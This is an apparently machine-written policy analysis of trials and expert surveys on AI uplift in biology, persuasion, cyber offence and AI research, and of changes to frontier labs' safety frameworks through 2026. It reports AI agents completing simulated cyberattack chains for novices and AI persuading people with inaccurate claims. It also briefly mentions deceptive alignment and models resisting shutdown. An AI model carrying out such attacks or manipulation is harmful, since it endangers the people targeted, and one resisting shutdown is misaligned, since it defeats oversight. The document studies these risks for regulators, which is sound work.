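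The laboratory results were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome.

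AI may still have made a difference, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or raising it 2.6 times. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, with success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

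There were signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The contrast between the tasks fits Musheno's account. More success at growing cells did not lead to more success overall, because nearly everyone failed at the other two core tasks.

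Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test results and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though those who used AI more heavily did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

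Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) later analysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Novices in 2025 therefore struggled partly because of bad advice, a weakness AI companies were already fixing, and not only because they lacked hands-on skill. But the analysis graded only the advice, so it does not show how many more novices would succeed at the bench with better advice.

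Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future version of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One plausible reason is that novices are only one of many causes of outbreaks.

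### Persuasion

AI is more persuasive than skilled people in direct competition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

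The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved it. AI's lead over each group has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
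|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters with AI in the second experiment only, while the others pool the experiments.)

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

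AI's lead seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups and versions of the AI, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

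When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

These participants had agreed to take part in a paid conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive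 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came last and its effect presumably had less time to fade. But Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

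The main obstacle to mass persuasion may therefore be getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each reader. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in the real world, despite the strong results in studies. A small effect could still matter if a company used AI to persuade hundreds of millions of users before a close vote. These experiments also don't cover a fraudster targeting one victim, or an AI system trying to win over the people who oversee it.

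### Cyber offence

In cyber offence, a trial of people using AI and a test of AI working alone gave very different results on the same challenges.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Jair Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was run at the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to technically trained users, attempted three simulated cyberattacks, each a chain of challenges. Half had access to AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

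Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped novices get started and stay motivated, rather than helping equally at every stage.

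In April 2026 the same organisation gave the challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's 4.6-generation models in Claude Code, a program that lets them run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human operators did little more than deal with stalled processes. People in the earlier trial had spent up to eight hours with a chatbot and mostly failed.

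A human uplift trial measures a person and a model together, so its results reflect the person's mistakes in understanding or using the model's advice. A test of the model alone omits those mistakes, so it exaggerates what a novice could do when the model can only give advice. Once the model can carry out the whole task, a novice needs only to install it and describe the goal, and the test of the model alone becomes the better guide. In Musheno's terms, the agents supplied nearly all the remaining rungs at once. Models have not reached this point in biology, because they still need someone or something to handle the materials.

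The agents' success doesn't show how many real attacks would succeed, because the challenges had no defenders trying to detect and stop the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests to include defenders. They also point out that AI may strengthen defence, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

Researchers don't yet know how skill affects uplift. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but the results were weaker for less skilled teams, the reverse of the pattern among RAND's participants. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that chose it may have differed in other ways. The difference between novices and technical users in RAND's study was also uncertain.

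Scores for a model acting alone also depend on how much computation the tester allows. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks. Performance rose steadily each time the testers multiplied the computation allowed per attempt, with no sign of levelling off. The same model could therefore fall below a legal threshold when tested with little computation and exceed it when tested with more.

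### AI research

No public trial has measured how much AI speeds up a leading company's research. The nearest substitutes are studies of programmers, since programming is a large part, but not all, of AI research.

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

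That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, which would often have been the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials of this kind will become harder to run as their results become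 more important.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven people said on at least two measures that their work had become ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public results from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

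The difference between speed and value matters for judging danger, because speeding up a task that wasn't delaying the research does little for the research as a whole. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display in a fraction of the usual time, although the display isn't important to the project.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60% still takes as long as before, so the project runs at most 1.7 times as fast. If AI instantly does 90% of the work, the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Most of the speedup comes when AI automates the last tasks that people still have to do.

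Those last things may be hard to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents outperformed humans on two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. It adds that such tests leave out features of real research, including ambiguous goals and long waits to find out whether an idea has worked. In a small study the report describes, forecasters put only an 18% chance on AI progress speeding up enough to fit six years of advances into two, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. By November 2026 METR was using Anthropic's internal data to estimate acceleration, an approach that needs no control group.

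### Reading a weight from the trials

A regulator who tried to derive a risk weight from these results would run into a different problem in each domain.

In biology, the effect is too uncertain to set a weight. The interval for a typical laboratory task runs from a slight hindrance to a gain of 2.6 times, so the trial is compatible with a weight of zero or a substantial one. In cyber offence, the effect changed too fast. A weight based on RAND's human trial would have been close to zero in January 2026 and far too low by April. A persuasion weight would depend on how people enter the conversation, since one open argument had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert ones. In AI research, even the direction of the effect was in doubt as recently as 2025, and the trial participants were not doing AI research.

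In persuasion, adding more claims brought diminishing returns, while in cyber offence, and perhaps in AI research, the largest effects come when a system can complete the whole job. A constant weight would tend to overstate the importance of late gains in persuasion and understate it in the other two domains.

The trials also can't be compared directly. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, whereas refusals slowed down half the people with AI in RAND's trial. Differences in safeguards could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between biology and cyber offence.

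Expert estimates like those Murray and colleagues collected could substitute for missing trials. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses the same approach for both the number of attackers and their chance of success. But RAND's two studies show how quickly such estimates can go out of date. A conversion that was accurate for people consulting a chatbot would have missed the effect of agents.

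There is a fair argument for testing some domains more carefully than others, even without exact measurements of harm. Legislatures often rank harms this way, and nothing in the trials suggests that skill at French is as dangerous as skill at hacking. But even if weights only need to express rough priorities, that doesn't help much with choosing the numbers, because the order of priority depends on which evidence the regulator uses. Persuasion would rank near the top if the regulator went by contests with human experts, but much lower if it went by evidence from ordinary chatbot use.

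### Choosing a test for a trigger

Domain triggers don't depend on harm rising at a constant rate, so they suit harms that increase suddenly. But the regulator still needs a test to find the level at which a system removes the last serious obstacle, and the trials show that such tests can err in either direction.

A biology trigger that applied whenever a model outscored most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test would have applied to o3 in early 2025. Months later, novices with similar models did no better than a control group at the core laboratory tasks. In cyber offence, a trigger based on a human trial would have had the opposite problem, failing to apply when it should have. When RAND published its finding of little uplift on 28 May 2026, agents that anyone could buy had already solved all the challenges.

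The early alarm in biology seems the more acceptable error. An epidemic can't be undone, and the models' advice improved within about a year, so a trigger that was premature in 2025 would have given developers time to prepare safeguards. It would also have caused some delay and some refusals for legitimate biologists. It would be sensible to use an inexpensive written test to require basic precautions, then a more realistic test to decide on stricter ones. For cyber offence, the realistic test should let agents act alone, with a stated compute budget.

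Lawmakers also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A trigger might, for example, cover any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the trigger would apply if the developer had to prove that the effect was below 2, but not if the regulator had to prove that it was above 2. Anterola and colleagues' rule for cyber triggers puts the burden on the regulator, because it requires the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold. That is reasonable for an automated test that anyone can repeat cheaply, but less so for a laboratory trial, which takes months and many volunteers and may still fail to detect a doubling.

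A trigger based on uplift also needs a defined baseline. If the baseline is the AI models already on sale, each new model might add only a little, and many small gains could together remove every obstacle without setting off the trigger. Comparing each model with the internet alone would catch the accumulated change, although METR's experience suggests that it will become harder to find people willing to work without AI.

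Finally, the trigger should name the people whose abilities it concerns. The trials in biology and cyber offence mostly involved novices or people of moderate skill, so they provide little evidence of what AI could do for a trained virologist or a state's hackers. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model. For example, a cyber trigger might apply to any system that lets an untrained person complete, within a day, an attack that untrained people can't complete without AI. On the harder attacks, this trigger would probably have applied to the agents of April 2026 but not to RAND's chatbots of 2025.

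## What expert surveys say about which domains matter most

The trials don't give a regulator reliable numbers for risk weights, so someone would have to set the weights by judgement. The European proposal to let an enforcement authority choose the weights mentions expert consensus but gives no procedure for reaching it. One possible procedure is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI.

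### How 272 experts judged 24 risks

To qualify, participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through referrals, professional networks, a database of authors and conference attendees, and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or by referral, 163 completed the survey. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. About two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

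The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw summaries of the previous round's ratings and the reasons for them, and could revise their answers. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

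These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
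| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The five have nearly the same severity scores, and the intervals overlap. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was still at least 5% for every risk.

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's). One expert thought misalignment was quite likely to cause a catastrophe if nothing changed, while another doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet.

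The order also depends on who answers. Each expert, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but 20th when specialists rated severity. Saeri and colleagues do not compare severity ratings by region or employer, though their data are public.

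### Why the ranking does not supply domain weights

The "dangerous capabilities" category includes weapons development, persuasion, cyber offence, AI development, deception and several other abilities. The four domains usually singled out all fall within it, so the 21.5% doesn't show whether biology deserves more weight than persuasion. The weapons and cyberattacks category doesn't show this either, because it combines biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons.

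The two categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two together would count some harm twice. Persuasion falls under even more categories, including disinformation and fraud. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable, and they suggest a follow-up on the differences within the highest-priority risks. Weighting the four domains separately would require that follow-up.

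Some of the other risks aren't abilities. Competitive dynamics, for example, means developers or states racing one another, so no test can score a model on it. The panel defines false information as coming from systems that inadvertently mislead people, and a model with better general knowledge should make fewer such mistakes. If a regulator gave general knowledge extra weight because false information ranked fifth, it would rate more accurate models as more dangerous.

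Even where a risk matched a domain, the experts' answers would support several different weights. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the ratio of their chances of catastrophe is 1.3, or 1.7 with mitigations.

The severity scale gives its top score, 5, both to a disaster that kills two million people and to one that kills everyone. It also counts ordinary losses as a catastrophe if their total is large enough. One expert put that threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it.

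### Forecasts for single domains

A risk weight should reflect how much the danger grows as a system improves, but the Delphi panel judged the total harm from AI. Forecasts that assume a system has a stated capability are closer to what a regulator needs.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, though some of it may reflect other differences forecasters imagined in a world with such AI. Because the estimate covers only one level of performance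 on one test, it could help set a biology trigger but isn't enough to set a weight.

The estimate depends heavily on safeguards. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports the median expert's forecasts for a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The risk would be 1.25% without new safeguards, but 0.4% if developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would cut the extra risk above the baseline from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. A biology weight based on these forecasts would therefore be more than nine times as large without the safeguards.

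The experts in that study underestimated how soon AI would reach high test scores. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In contrast, forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and the 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were the most accurate, with 16%, although the groups were too small for the order to be certain.

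The same 77 people disagreed widely about the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of them estimated 0.005% or less and another quarter estimated 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate AI's effect on one cyberattack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. The experts also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI could solve harder tasks. A legal threshold would probably apply at those high levels of ability, where the estimates are least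 certain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now.

A survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* ranks threats within cyber offence. Finding vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons came first, with 52% of respondents rating it a critical risk. The ranking could help a regulator choose which cyber skills to test, but the share of people who call a threat critical doesn't show how much harm they expect from it.

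Newer surveys cover more domains but don't put them on a common scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's predictions of deaths in AI-caused catastrophes, financial losses from cybercrime, and democratic backsliding. An earlier survey of the same panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and its effects on technology companies. To get weights from such forecasts, someone would still have to decide how many dollars of cybercrime losses are as bad as a given decline in democracy.

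### Two ways to turn judgements into weights

One survey method is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the domains and then average the results. It is quick, and it forces experts to make trade-offs. But the results can depend on how the regulator draws up the list. If the regulator lists biological and chemical weapons separately, experts may give the two more points in total than they would have given a single entry for both.

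The other method is to compare domains in pairs. Suppose an expert considers biology twice as important as cyber offence, cyber offence three times as important as persuasion, and biology four times as important as persuasion. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that biology is six times as important as persuasion. A common solution is to calculate, for each domain, the geometric mean of its ratios to all the domains, including itself:

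- biology: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- cyber offence: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- persuasion: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing each result by their sum gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

People often find pairs easier to judge than a long list, and if an expert's answers are very inconsistent, the regulator knows to ask what the expert meant. But the number of questions grows quickly as items are added. Four domains make 6 pairs, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study would make 276.

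With either method, asking which domain is more "important" risks confusing importance with exchange rates, as described earlier. A better question is how many extra points in persuasion would worry the expert as much as ten extra points in biology. The question should also state the starting scores, because ten points may matter much more at one level than at another.

### One system, two panels

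Suppose a regulator restricts any system with a weighted total of at least 0.50, and asks two panels to set the weights. The first panel, made up of biosecurity specialists, points to the death toll of a pandemic and to how little eight weeks of covert persuasion changed people's opinions. The second, made up of election researchers, points out that AI beat elite debaters, while novices with AI did no better than a control group at core laboratory tasks. Both panels use the same test results for System E.

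| Domain | System E's score | Biosecurity panel's weight | Election panel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Cyber offence | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Persuasion | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| AI research | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All other domains (average) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weighted total | | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The rule restricts System E under the election panel's weights but not under the biosecurity panel's. If each panel has ten members and the regulator averages all 20 sets of weights, System E's total is 0.4975 and the rule does not apply. If one more election researcher with the same views joins, the total rises to 0.501 and the rule applies, so the system's legal status depends on who accepted an invitation to join the panels.

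A persuasion trigger at 0.75 would cover System E regardless of the weight given to biology. The panels would probably disagree about how persuasive a system can safely be, and so about where to set the trigger, but they would not have to compare the risks of persuasion with those of pandemics.

### Whether to rely on expert weights

The best reason to use expert weights is that they make value judgements public, whereas nobody has to defend equal weights. If a regulator publishes a panel's weights and reasons, a company or a court can challenge the panel's assumptions, and a new panel can revise the weights when the evidence changes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates because specific numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. The range of forecasts narrowed after the laboratory trial, which suggests that experts respond to evidence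 and to one another.

However, a weight of 0.45 looks like a measurement even if the experts were guessing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues try to reduce overconfidence with a four-step procedure for each estimate, and let experts revise their estimates after a group discussion. These methods can correct misunderstandings, but they can't replace missing evidence. Small errors in a weight can also change the result, as with Mistral Large in the earlier example.

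Panel selection is a harder problem. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They add that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Using superforecasters instead wouldn't clearly help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions. A regulator shouldn't take the biology weight from one kind of panel and the persuasion weight from another, because the ratio of the two weights might reflect differences between the panels more than differences in danger.

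Averaging makes sense when experts are estimating the same fact, such as the chance of an epidemic, because their errors may partly cancel. It makes less sense when they disagree about values. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, a question that forecasting skill cannot answer. In the example, the pooled weight for persuasion is 0.20, four times the biosecurity panel's weight and little more than half the election panel's.

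A regulator could therefore ask experts for the likelihood and size of each harm and leave the comparison between kinds of harm to elected legislators. It could also calculate the result separately for each group of experts and send a system for closer testing if the results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they do for System E.

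## How the list of feared domains has changed since 2023

Developers have to plan around risk weights for years after they are chosen. The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the closest thing to a record of how long a set of weights would have lasted. In these largely voluntary documents, each company lists the capabilities it fears most, the level of capability at which it will act, and the safeguards it will apply.

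All three companies use domain triggers, and none adds up scores across domains. OpenAI gave its reasons in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Abilities in different domains may improve at different rates, so it chose to act when the risk rose in any one category instead of waiting for all of them to rise. Separate categories also let specialists design the tests and let the company respond with narrower measures.

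### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy included AI research and a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". It rated each category low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to deploy a model that was still above medium after safeguards.

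In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five conditions for tracking a capability. There must be a plausible route to harm, a way to measure the capability, and a severe outcome, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the conditions. The rest of the list changed:

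- Persuasion left the framework. OpenAI said it did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need solutions from society as a whole. The company kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting formal thresholds. It pointed to the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and to the secrecy of the relevant knowledge, which prevents full study outside a classified setting.
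- OpenAI split up model autonomy. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list because a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI could do irremediable harm. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models immature.

Only some of these reasons concern the size of the danger. Scarce fissile material makes a nuclear attack less likely, but the secrecy of weapons design only makes the risk harder to test. A regulator that copied its weights from OpenAI's list would have given less weight to nuclear risk partly because a private company lacked access to classified information.

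When OpenAI changed how it treated persuasion, its recent models had already reached medium risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Models rated medium could already be released, so these models did not need the change, but the next rating up would have required OpenAI to add safeguards first. Fortune (2025) found that experts were divided. Some praised the clearer categories, while others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, were worried. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

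OpenAI also changed how it defines risk levels within a category. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, so a model can reach the critical level more easily. OpenAI was still applying that wording in September 2026.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation, and Anthropic leaves out cyber

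Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025 the company reorganised it around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025).

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its list. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of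 models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It merges misalignment with AI research and adds lower "tracked" levels in some domains, so that the company can spot less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and argues that very expensive security would not be justified because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also looked to society for the remedy but took persuasion off its list, whereas Google DeepMind kept manipulation on its list with moderate precautions. A regulator could use these two policies to justify a persuasion weight of either zero or a modest positive value.

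Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are the closest thing to risk weights in any of the three policies. The company recommends the same level for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and manipulation, a higher one for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and an even higher one for AI that can replace a whole research team. These levels also reflect who might steal the model and how much the security would slow innovation, so they do not rank the domains by harm alone.

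Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint for further testing in October 2024, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, because rapid advances could exceed its ability to evaluate models and might be an early sign of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that substantially helps the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two to clarify which capabilities would need protections beyond its existing plans.

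Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it now has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The other two concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research in key domains. None covers persuasion or cyber offence, although *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that the company noted in 2024 that cyber operations "require significant investigation".

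| Domain | OpenAI, Dec 2023 | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | No | Exploratory | No |
| AI research | Within autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Yes | Research only | No | Yes | No |
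| Autonomy or misalignment | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Biology and AI research are on every list in some form, and every list except Anthropic's includes cyber offence. Most of the changes affected persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy. A regulator could therefore have kept triggers for the same three of the four usual domains since 2023, but it would have had to revisit their levels.

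### When companies declared thresholds reached

The companies' declarations moved from biology to cyber offence and then to AI research:

| Date | Company | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applies stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
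| September 2026 | OpenAI | Rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Says it has met its AI research threshold |

Both biology decisions were precautions. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

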